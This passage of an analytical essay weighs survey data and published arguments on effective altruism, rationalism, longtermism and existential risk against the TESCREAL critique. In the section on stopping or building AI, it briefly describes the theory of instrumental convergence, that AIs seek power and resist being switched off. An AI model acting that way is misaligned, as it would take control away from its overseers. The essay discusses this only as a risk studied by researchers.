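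Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reported that more involved groups leaned towards longtermist causes, and Moss and Schmiess found the same a year later. This evidence is consistent with Torres's claim that the most influential people in the movement hold the more radical views, but it doesn't establish it. The published averages imply that about 57 per cent of respondents counted as highly engaged, which is too large a group to consist of leaders. A survey of the few hundred people who run the organisations might produce quite different results.

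Even highly engaged effective altruists would, on average, spend 55.7 per cent of the movement's resources on people and animals in the near term, so they are not uniformly longtermist.

The gap between highly engaged and less engaged respondents can be used to estimate how much the uneven recruitment matters. Suppose only one in five effective altruists is highly engaged. The average share for longtermist causes would then fall from 35.0 to about 31.5 per cent (0.2 × 38.9 + 0.8 × 29.7), and the share for helping people in the near term would rise from 36.6 to about 42.6 per cent. Near-term causes would have a larger lead, but longtermism would remain a large minority interest. This estimate assumes that less engaged people who skipped the survey resemble those who took it, which may not be true.

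The reason engagement and longtermism go together is less clear. In 2019, 42 per cent of respondents said that they had changed their main cause since joining, and 54 per cent of those, or about 23 per cent of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic risks. They may have picked up these beliefs as a package from the group, as Converse thought people do, or they may have been persuaded by good arguments. People who were never drawn to longtermism may also have left, or come to describe themselves as less engaged because they felt out of place.

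### Moral and political views

In the LessWrong census, 61.8 per cent of respondents said the moral philosophy they most identified with was consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. Another 14.6 per cent chose virtue ethics, which centres on good character, and 7.9 per cent chose deontology, which centres on duties and rules. The remaining 15.7 per cent chose another answer or none.

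So most rationalists are consequentialists, but a large minority are not. The census doesn't distinguish consequentialists who would act on any calculation, however strange, from those who think that breaking rules usually turns out badly. Torres's worry about ends that justify any means applies only to the first kind.

The 2024 survey of effective altruists included questions about particular ideas but none about moral theory in general. One reader wanted more detail on political beliefs, and the survey team replied that they would like more detail on moral views as well.

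Among effective altruists, 70 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right, while 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian. LessWrong respondents chose from a list of labels, most often liberal (36.4 per cent), libertarian (27.5 per cent) and social democrat (17.8 per cent), followed by conservative (5.0 per cent). Three called themselves reactionaries and one a social Darwinist.

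These figures count against the claim in some early press coverage that the two movements belong to the political right. The libertarian share on LessWrong may reflect the influence of the Extropians, but many American programmers with no connection to them are also libertarians. The political questions provide almost no evidence on the eugenics charge, because a person on the centre-left may favour selecting embryos for intelligence, and hardly anyone with such views would tick "social Darwinist".

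### Cryonics, life extension and intelligence

The nearest the census comes to measuring transhumanism is its question about cryonics.

Thirteen of the 262 LessWrong users surveyed, or 5.0 per cent, had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. Another 25.2 per cent wanted to sign up but had not got round to it or could not do so where they lived, 36.3 per cent were considering it, and 29.8 per cent did not want it. Torres's memory of the cryonics tags can still be accurate, since it concerns friends near the centre of the movement in an earlier period, but it does not describe the people who use LessWrong now. Even so, about two-thirds of respondents were at least considering cryonics, which would be surprising in most other groups.

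Respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent that cryonics works, and 25 per cent on a question labelled "anti-agathics", an old science-fiction word for drugs that halt ageing. These probabilities measure what people think technology can do, not what they want. Andy McKenzie analysed the 2023 census and reported, in a post listed on LessWrong, that people's odds for cryonics were only weakly related to their interest in signing up.

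The survey team also asked by what year the Singularity would occur. The median answer was 2040, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2032 to 2060. The question presupposes that it will occur. About 200 of the 279 respondents gave a year, and the others may have rejected the premise, had no opinion or been in a hurry. The answers therefore provide little evidence of how many rationalists are singularitarians, and no evidence of whether they look forward to the event.

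In the question closest to human enhancement, Screwtape asked how much people would pay for five more points of IQ, assuming the gain was real and not a quirk of the test. The median answer was $20,000, and a few very large bids raised the mean to about $82,500. Nobody gave a negative price. Screwtape wanted to check whether people's valuations were consistent with one another, though one respondent had guessed at a hidden interest in raising adult intelligence.

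Many people with no interest in transhumanism would probably like to be cleverer, so the bids show little without a comparison group. It is more telling that the census asked about IQ at all. Besides inviting the bids, it asked for people's IQ and college admission test scores, and the *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) again set aside five questions for intellect, the same number as for basic demographics. Gebru and Torres say that the bundle inherited a preoccupation with IQ, and they have a point about the rationalists' interest in the subject, whatever its source. The census did not ask about choosing embryos or altering genes, and the survey of effective altruists did not include either among its causes and ideas.

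### The chance of catastrophe

The median LessWrong respondent put the probability of a global catastrophe at 30 per cent, and the mean was 38.7 per cent. Of the 236 people who answered, a quarter said 10 per cent or less and a quarter said about 65 per cent or more. The question wasn't specific to AI, but respondents often wrote in AI alignment when Screwtape asked for the most important problem in their field, which gives some idea of what they had in mind.

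The rationalists' answers fit Brennan's point that the risk people worry about is not tiny. Effective altruists rated AI as a priority but did not give odds in the same set of questions, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

### How far the two communities overlap

In the LessWrong census, 26.0 per cent of respondents said they were members of the effective altruist community, 30.6 per cent said "sorta" and 43.4 per cent said no. The figures for the AI alignment community were similar, at 23.8, 28.8 and 47.3 per cent.

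It is harder to measure how many effective altruists are rationalists. Screwtape looked for a survey of effective altruists that asked a similar question about rationalism and couldn't find one. The available data only cover how people found effective altruism. In one earlier survey wave, 12 per cent of respondents had first heard of it through LessWrong. The figure was 26 per cent among supporters of AI and long-term causes, so this route was more common in the part of the movement closest to existential risk.

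*EA Survey 2022* listed LessWrong and Alexander's blog among the routes into effective altruism that had become less common. The most common were now personal contacts (22.6 per cent), 80,000 Hours (13.5 per cent) and a book, article or blog post (13.1 per cent). Fewer than 1 per cent of that year's respondents reached the survey through a link from LessWrong.

In Alexander's reader survey, 656 people called themselves effective altruists without qualification, almost a third of the number who took the effective altruists' own survey that winter. How many people answered both is unknown. Still, the shrinking LessWrong figures don't show that effective altruists have stopped reading rationalist writers.

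Taken together, the surveys suggest that most rationalists have at least a loose tie to effective altruism, but that most effective altruists did not come in through rationalism. This uneven overlap is to be expected when a smaller, older community has supplied many members to a larger one. Many people in each movement would therefore meet Torres's 2023 definition by association.

### Whether the tenets go together

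The 2024 survey of effective altruists allows a partial check on whether people who accept one tenet tend to accept others.

Pedersen and Moss found moderate positive associations among longtermism, risk neutrality, support for low-probability projects, and the belief that digital minds hold most of the future's value. People who held these ideas tended to prioritise AI more and global poverty and climate change less. Those who prioritised AI also tended to reject deferring to mainstream experts.

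This is the best survey evidence for the bundle. Strong longtermists are more likely than other effective altruists to believe that most of what matters will happen in nonbiological minds, which looks like the beginning of the worldview Gebru and Torres describe. The evidence supports nothing beyond that. All four ideas belong to longtermism or to the arithmetic behind it, so the links are between closely related ideas. Logic also explains the links, because anyone who accepts risk-neutral arithmetic and very large estimates of future populations has a reason to accept longtermism. Some of the association may also come from engagement, since highly engaged people lean towards both AI and longtermist causes.

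Among the effective altruists surveyed, concern about AI was partly tied to longtermist ideas, but those ideas had almost no relation to the priority people gave to biosecurity and nuclear security. Two effective altruists who disagree completely about the far future are about equally likely to want more spent on preventing pandemics.

Screwtape's summary of the LessWrong census reports the answers to each question separately, so it can't fully show which answers the same people gave, but the totals set some limits. Thirteen people had signed up for cryonics, and 69 called themselves effective altruists. Even if all thirteen were effective altruists, 56 of the 69, or 81 per cent, had not signed up. Individual answers would allow a fuller test. Screwtape published those of respondents who agreed to it, and Astral Codex Ten offers those of about 5,500 readers for download.

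Most letters of the acronym would remain out of reach.

| Movement | What the newest surveys measured |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Cryonics, the odds of halting ageing, and the price of extra IQ points, on LessWrong only |
| Extropianism | Nothing, apart from how many people are libertarians |
| Singularitarianism | The expected year of the Singularity, on LessWrong only |
| Cosmism | Nothing; the statement about digital minds comes nearest |
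| Rationalism | Membership of the community |
| Effective altruism | Membership, engagement and favoured causes |
| Longtermism | One statement and a share of resources, among effective altruists only |

Torres now classifies people as TESCREALists by whether they think people ought to create posthuman species, but neither survey included a question about this. One LessWrong respondent, asked to describe their politics in their own words, wrote "TESCREAL with Reactionary Characteristics", presumably as a joke.

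### Who left, who was candid, and who works on extinction

The number of effective altruists who answered the survey fell by about 40 per cent in the two years after Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed in late 2022. If some kinds of members were more likely to leave than others, the 2024 results describe a movement with a different makeup from the one Gebru and Torres wrote about in 2023.

One reader suspected that people on the left had quit because of the scandals. The survey team tracked individuals between waves and found little sign of this. Among those who placed themselves on the left in 2022, 77 per cent did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73 per cent of the centre-left and 74 per cent of the centre. The few on the right were somewhat less likely to reappear. People who didn't reappear may have left the movement, ignored the survey or used a new email address. There was a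 bigger change among those who answered both surveys, with 27 per cent of the former left describing themselves as centre-left in 2024.

A more serious possibility is that people left because they disagreed about causes, and nobody has tested this in the same way. According to Longterm Wiki, Rethink Priorities found falling satisfaction and growing disengagement in a survey it ran in December 2023 and January 2024, and one complaint was that the movement put too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. If people with this complaint stopped answering the surveys, their absence partly explains AI's rise to the top of the list.

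Respondents may also not have answered frankly. Just over 90 per cent of those who took the effective altruists' survey logged in to an account or gave an email address, so they could be tracked but weren't anonymous to the people running it. Moss, whose team runs the survey, describes its main work as private commissions for core effective altruist and longtermist organisations. An applicant for a longtermist grant might hesitate to call longtermism wrong, and a member tired of bad press might hesitate to endorse digital minds. These pressures would bias the results in opposite directions, and the data can't show which is stronger. When Screwtape asked people on LessWrong whether they had answered honestly and accurately, all 258 who replied said yes.

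A final limitation of these surveys is that few respondents study extinction. Among effective altruists, 18.5 per cent said research was their main way of having an impact, which includes research on poverty and farm animals as well as AI. In the LessWrong census, 41 people worked or studied in AI, a category that includes ordinary commercial AI. Only 42.4 per cent of highly engaged effective altruists worked full time on any cause they considered important. An epidemiologist or volcanologist who works on global catastrophes but has no connection to either movement would have had no reason to fill in either survey.

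## What existential-risk researchers say they believe, and where they disagree

Two surveys went beyond the movements' members and questioned working researchers directly, but both asked only about AI. On posthumans and space settlement, the best evidence is what researchers have published under their own names.

### Two surveys of people who work on AI

In 2024, alongside its survey of effective altruists, AE Studio surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers. It promised a $40 donation for each eligible response and found nearly all the respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so the sample leans towards people who read the movements' own websites. Most were under 30, though 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and the respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

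Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment. Like the effective altruists, they misjudged one another's views. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did.

AE Studio asked only the effective altruists about longtermism, so the survey doesn't measure how many alignment researchers are longtermists. The closest evidence is that over 70 per cent of the two samples combined had very low discount rates, meaning that they preferred a larger sum of money later to a smaller one now. AE Studio thought this made sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers", but people who will wait for a larger payment may have no view about the far future. Among the personality and moral scores AE Studio tested, the best predictor of support for a pause was how much respondents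 valued personal liberty, which has no obvious connection with the far future.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a wider group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics and 9.3 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of whom he had found through a fellowship programme in Cambridge. The safety group appears to have had only seven or eight people, because the published career percentages fit 86 people, eight of them in safety, and the safety group's averages are exactly what seven people's answers would produce. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

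| Statement, in short | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |

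Field found that answers clustered into two outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that they may not be able to control. People who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that we could always switch a misbehaving system off. This is constraint in Converse's sense, since one answer helps to predict the others. But the beliefs Field linked are all about how AI works or how much to worry about it, so they don't show whether the same people want to live forever.

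Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms, including "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Among academics, 80 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Yet 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So most of these experts did not get their concern from Yudkowsky's writings, at least not directly. The concern may not be strong, because 43 per cent of respondents called the risks overstated, which means at least one in five agreed with both statements.

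Two results are more favourable to Gebru and Torres. The safety researchers were much more willing than the others to believe that AIs could have welfare that matters, which people would have to believe to value a future of digital minds. And when Field asked when we should build AGI, most of them chose "eventually, but not soon" over "never". This fits Torres's view that the opposing camps differ mainly about timing. The group had only seven or eight people, so neither result is strong evidence. A person could also give either answer without accepting the rest of the bundle; for example, someone who thinks that AIs could suffer has a reason not to build them.

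### Whether the case needs longtermism

In April 2022, Alexander complained in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that effective altruists were introducing AI risk by asking people to care about the year 30,000. He thought this was oddly roundabout, because many forecasters expected very powerful AI within decades, so an AI that nobody could control "might kill you and everyone you know". So might the pandemics and nuclear wars that longtermist funds were trying to prevent.

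This argument uses the same arithmetic as Brennan's. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Alexander had some trouble constructing a case in which a longtermist and someone who cares only about the living would disagree. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

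Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put the argument in the form that American government agencies use. They started with Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. By these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

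They then estimated that a package of better disease surveillance, arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assumed that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations count for nothing.

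Shulman and Thornley also give a political reason for leaving longtermism out of arguments to governments. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. That could mean cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, so Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to argue from ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. The main projects this wouldn't justify are refuges and the like, which do little for people now alive. The two researchers think governments should fund these only as far as the present public wants to.

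The argument starts from Ord's figures, so it depends on longtermists' estimates of risk, though not on longtermist values. Shulman and Thornley reply that the risks only have to exceed some low value for the argument to hold. The 0.1-point reduction is also their own judgement.

The price per life saved worldwide raises a more awkward problem. Cutting the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives, at $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which lowers the price to $16,000. Alexander's figures for the best health charities come to about $4,300 per life. Some projects in the package must be far better value than the average, and the package would also prevent smaller disasters. Still, the present-generation argument justifies government spending on these risks much more easily than it justifies an effective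 altruist choosing them over malaria.

MacAskill replied to Alexander that the two groups agreed only for the time being, and he doubted that they agreed even then. He preferred to promote his actual goal, in case the facts changed. He argued that if people heard only that AI was dangerous and important, some would notice how much they could gain from it, judge the risk small and become accelerationists.

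The present-generation argument does not require any tenet of the TESCREAL bundle, so worrying about extinction is very poor evidence that a researcher is a TESCREAList. But Alexander, Shulman and Thornley were writing mainly for effective altruists and longtermists, about how to present a case that many of those readers already accepted on other grounds. The dispute among these three writers is therefore partly about advocacy.

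### How much the far future adds

Some philosophers think longtermists have miscalculated the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad argued this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), written while he was at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre where longtermists also worked. For the sake of argument, he accepted their moral premises, including the total view, on which a future is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it.

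Thorstad disputes Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplied 10^16 future lives by 10^-8. Thorstad points out that those lives exist only if humanity survives ten million centuries, each with its own risk. Even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. Bostrom's reduction would therefore require cutting the risk in every century, including remote ones that nobody alive can influence, by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

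A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If existential risk, *r*, is 20 per cent in every century, the expected number of future centuries is four. Removing all the risk from the present century, and changing nothing later, raises the expected number to 1/*r*, or five. The gain is one century, and it would be the same if *r* were 1 per cent or 50 per cent. With a population of 10 billion living for a hundred years each, the gain is 10 billion lives, far fewer than 10^16.

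Thorstad applied the point to a well-known estimate of the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1 per cent of its current level. In the most favourable of the estimate's three models, the programme saved a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad added a 20 per cent risk per century from all sources and let the programme affect only the present century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, above his benchmark of about $100 for good global health work. With a background risk of only 1 per cent, it fell to between $13 and $50, below the benchmark. The other two models assume that biological catastrophes are rarer, and they give a cost of at least $1,800 even with the 1 per cent background risk.

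So longtermists who are more pessimistic about the coming centuries have less reason to spend money on reducing existential risk in this one. Thorstad develops this result in *High risk, low reward* and identifies the usual response, the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak, and concludes that reducing the risk may be valuable but not astronomically valuable.

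Defenders of longtermism have answered Thorstad at length. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. Even if the time of perils has only a 1 per cent chance of being real, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 0.01 × 0.01 × 10^16 lives, or a trillion. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) also defends the conclusion that preventing extinction matters enormously, while calling his objections "consistently thoughtful".

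Thorstad shares his opponents' moral premises but questions their defence that the danger will end. The most familiar reasons for expecting it to end draw on other parts of the TESCREAL bundle. One is that a friendly superintelligence will protect humanity, which is close to singularitarianism. Another is that people will spread to other planets, which is close to cosmism. Strong longtermists therefore have some use for beliefs from the other movements, and Gebru and Torres are right that such beliefs fit together, at least for people who rely on the largest numbers.

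*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the arguments for this view are weak, the case for longtermism is weaker too, and working on poverty or climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

### Counting future people, and the right time to build

Longtermists usually start from the total view or something near it, which people with a person-affecting view reject. Suffering-focused researchers think that preventing great suffering matters more than ensuring that future people exist. Shulman and Thornley call longtermism "a big tent" and note that some longtermists are suffering-focused. One example is Tomasik, who opposes settling space.

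These differences have practical consequences. The clearest example is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which surprised many of his readers. Bostrom asks when to build superintelligence if only people now alive count. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* that it immediately kills everyone, lengthens the average life if

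(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The answer depends heavily on that hope of a very long life. If the gain were only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom's first model allows only two options, launching AGI now or never. In his later models, waiting makes AI safer, and the best delay is usually a few years at most. The longest waits make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate to slow pace, because with quick progress a long wait is unnecessary and with almost no progress it is useless. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should get to AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

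The total view can lead to the opposite advice. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be justified if they lower existential risk. About 62 million people now die each year. The next table shows how much delaying superintelligence by a year must reduce the risk of extinction to make up for those deaths, assuming superintelligence would prevent them all. The two middle rows use Thorstad's assumptions about a constant risk.

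| Lives that extinction would cost | Number | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8 billion | 0.78 percentage points |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk in every century | 40 billion | 0.16 points |
| Future people too, with a 1% risk in every century | 990 billion | 0.006 points |
| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 10^16 | Less than a millionth of a point |

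A person who accepts the last row should be willing to wait for centuries, while a person who accepts the first may want to hurry if a year of safety research achieves little. This is awkward for the claim that longtermism drives the race to build AGI, because longtermist arithmetic, applied consistently, favors waiting. Someone can also reject longtermism and still hold other views in the TESCREAL bundle. Bostrom's case for speed doesn't count future people, but it is transhumanist because it depends entirely on defeating old age. MacAskill had worried about much the same combination of views in his reply to Alexander.

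Bostrom adopted the person-affecting view as one way of looking at the problem and left the impersonal view for later work. Haggstrom, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, criticized this choice in *Full speed ahead!*, calling the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He cares about future generations, which the model leaves out. He also doubts that ordinary people would trade a serious chance of dying in 2030 for the hope of living to 1,000. This is a fair objection to using the model as policy, but it doesn't affect the narrower result about life expectancy.

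### Whether humanity should have successors

Torres now defines a TESCREAList as someone who thinks people ought to create posthumans, so disagreement about whether to create them would divide the TESCREAL bundle more deeply than any disagreement about calculations. The best-known writers on existential risk disagree about this less than one might expect.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020) he says that "humanity" should include any new moral agents our descendants may become or create, and that keeping our species forever as it is might waste most of that potential. He wants people to make the world safe first, then reflect for a long time before choosing a future. He expects a good future to include posthumans, but leaves the decision to later generations.

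MacAskill is less specific about what a good future would look like. In his essay series *Better Futures* (2025), he asks whether altruists should put more effort into improving the future than into ensuring survival. According to a summary of the series, he argues that raising the value of the future from 10 per cent of the best possible to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing every risk to survival. This holds if the chance of survival is 80 per cent, because 0.8 × 12.5 and 1 × 10 are both 10. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he says that if we merely survive, we will probably get only a small fraction of what was possible.

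That way of measuring the future could support Torres's suspicion. Fin Moorhouse, who worked on the series with MacAskill, acknowledged in a discussion thread that our world with all the pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, but said it would be a mistake to think of such a world as barren. He also discussed "humanity forever" views, whose holders are less open to a future with different values, and said that the essays make these views look harder to defend but don't refute them. MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could steer towards a very good future without having settled what it is. Someone who wanted human beings to stay human could accept that aim, but might not be confident about where it would lead.

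Yudkowsky wants AI development to stop, but he also wants there to be posthumans eventually. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares appear to favour building superintelligence after some very long delay, and that they suggest genetically engineering a team of "supergeniuses" to help humanity through the transition. Torres accuses the two of hiding a transhumanist agenda. They do have one, but it is hard to call it hidden because they published these suggestions alongside their book.

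Bostrom is the most openly welcoming of the four, but even his recent paper is about longer and healthier lives for existing people, and he says its argument doesn't need more radical possibilities such as mind uploading. Haggstrom, a fierce critic of the paper, says that Bostrom has not joined those who favour replacing humanity with AIs.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In four of its chains on survival and succession, each from a different speaker, AI carries life from Earth to other worlds. The paper classes these four as optimistic arguments about AI. Ord and Yudkowsky hope for something similar, but they are among the people most worried about AI.

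On Torres's stricter test, the label fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky well, Ord fairly well and MacAskill less clearly. These four have greatly influenced how others think about existential risk. No one has surveyed later researchers about these views, but MacAskill complains that future-minded altruists concentrate on survival, which suggests that many spend little time on what should follow it.

### Stopping AI or building it carefully

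Yudkowsky and Soares put their case for stopping AI development in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns a similar demand into a policy proposal. The word "premature" in its title leaves room for building superintelligence one day.

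The alternative is to work on safety inside the companies that are building the most capable systems. Many researchers who do this also want the race to slow down. In AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid safety work that might also make AI more capable, even though about two-thirds favoured a pause or a dramatic slowdown. AE Studio's explanation is that these researchers think the companies are already moving so fast that safety work adds little to the speed. A researcher can also want everyone to stop but see no point in stopping alone. *An International Agreement* describes worried developers as caught in this kind of collective action problem.

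The two sides differ mainly in how great they think the danger is. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement* cites much lower figures in support of caution. Bengio gave a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe in 2023, and in a survey that year 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Someone who believes the chance is 20 per cent can reasonably think that careful work might reduce it to 5 per cent, but someone who believes it is 99 per cent will think careful work by a company that intends to go ahead is almost useless.

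They also trust different evidence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom helped develop the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that AIs with almost any goal will tend to seek power and resist being switched off, because both help with most goals. Haggstrom complains that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dismisses this theory based on his experience building AI systems, without saying what he learned that refutes it. Field's results show a similar divide on a small scale. His most worried respondents knew the theoretical concepts better than the others but were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

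All of this is compatible with Torres's picture of two wings of one family, because the leading advocates on both sides eventually hope for superintelligence. The picture is less accurate outside that circle. Some experts in Field's survey said we should never build AGI, and they were especially doubtful that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. They share the researchers' fear but reject the goal that is supposed to produce it.

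Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he was shocked that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Two people could agree about the probability of disaster, the value of future lives and the appeal of a posthuman world, and still disagree about whether a few companies may take the risk for everyone else.

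## Whether the movements' origins explain present commitments

Gebru and Torres's case is mainly historical. They trace the goal of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics and conclude, in the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that "as a result" many of the eugenicists' racist, classist and ableist attitudes remain. If that inference is sound, the disagreements among existential-risk researchers matter less than they seem to, because the field's origins would still shape it whatever its members say about posthumans or the far future. The argument requires both that the history is accurate and that a field's origins continue to shape it in this way.

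### From an email list to the Centre for Effective Altruism

Bostrom posted to the Extropians' email list in the mid-1990s, as a student in London. Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg were also on it. Over the next fifteen years, members of this small group founded or helped to sponsor several of the organisations that Gebru and Torres list.

| Year | Organisation | Founders | Link to what came before |
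|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | World Transhumanist Association | Bostrom and David Pearce | Bostrom came from the Extropian list |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky, with two donors | Yudkowsky came from the same list |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom | Sandberg was an early hire |
| 2009 | LessWrong | Yudkowsky | It grew out of a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote and Bostrom's institute sponsored |
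| 2009 | Giving What We Can | Ord and MacAskill | Ord already had a post at Bostrom's institute |
| 2011 | Centre for Effective Altruism | MacAskill, Ord and others | It brought together Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours |

The Future of Humanity Institute began with a seed grant that paid for a few people for three years, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom told the magazine that he had wanted "brainpower especially", and also people willing to work without an established method, so it isn't surprising that he found one of them among the Extropians.

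The descent that Gebru and Torres describe is real as far as LessWrong, but the link to effective altruism is looser. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least a tenth of their lifetime income to the most effective charities, and Futures Garden's *Effective Altruism* reports that Ord promised to give away everything he earned above about £18,000. Ord's employer connects him to the Extropians, but the pledge did not come from them.

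Most of the people who have told this history took part in it, including Torres and Bostrom. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls his account an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's closing notice, AI laboratories, government agencies, nonprofits and university centres now pursue its topics. Many of the people who took up those topics at those organisations never worked with anyone from the email list.

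### How Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002

The founding paper, Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, came out in an online journal that had started four years earlier as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. In it, Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. If an existential risk came about, it would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do lasting and severe damage to what that life could become.

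That definition doesn't mention posthumans, but Bostrom refers to them when he explains what a loss of potential would be.

| Class | What happens | Does the definition need posthumans? |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | No |
| Crunch | People survive but never reach posthumanity | Yes |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow and mostly undesirable form | Yes |
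| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value | Yes |

Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives, which people might one day become. It follows that humanity would suffer an existential disaster if it stayed at the technology of 2002 forever, even if people were content. Bostrom accepted this, and wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil".

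Torres is right that the term "existential risk" originally included a transhumanist idea. The word "Earth-originating" in Bostrom's definition also gives some support to Torres's later accusation that many people in the field don't mind whether our species survives. Read strictly, the definition would not count the replacement of humanity by worthy machines as a disaster.

Researchers who study volcanic winters, asteroids and pandemics work almost entirely on what Bostrom called "bangs", sudden disasters that cause human extinction. Believing that such disasters matter doesn't require any belief about posthumans. Bostrom thought bangs much more likely than "crunches", in which humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. He put the total chance of an existential disaster at no less than 25 per cent.

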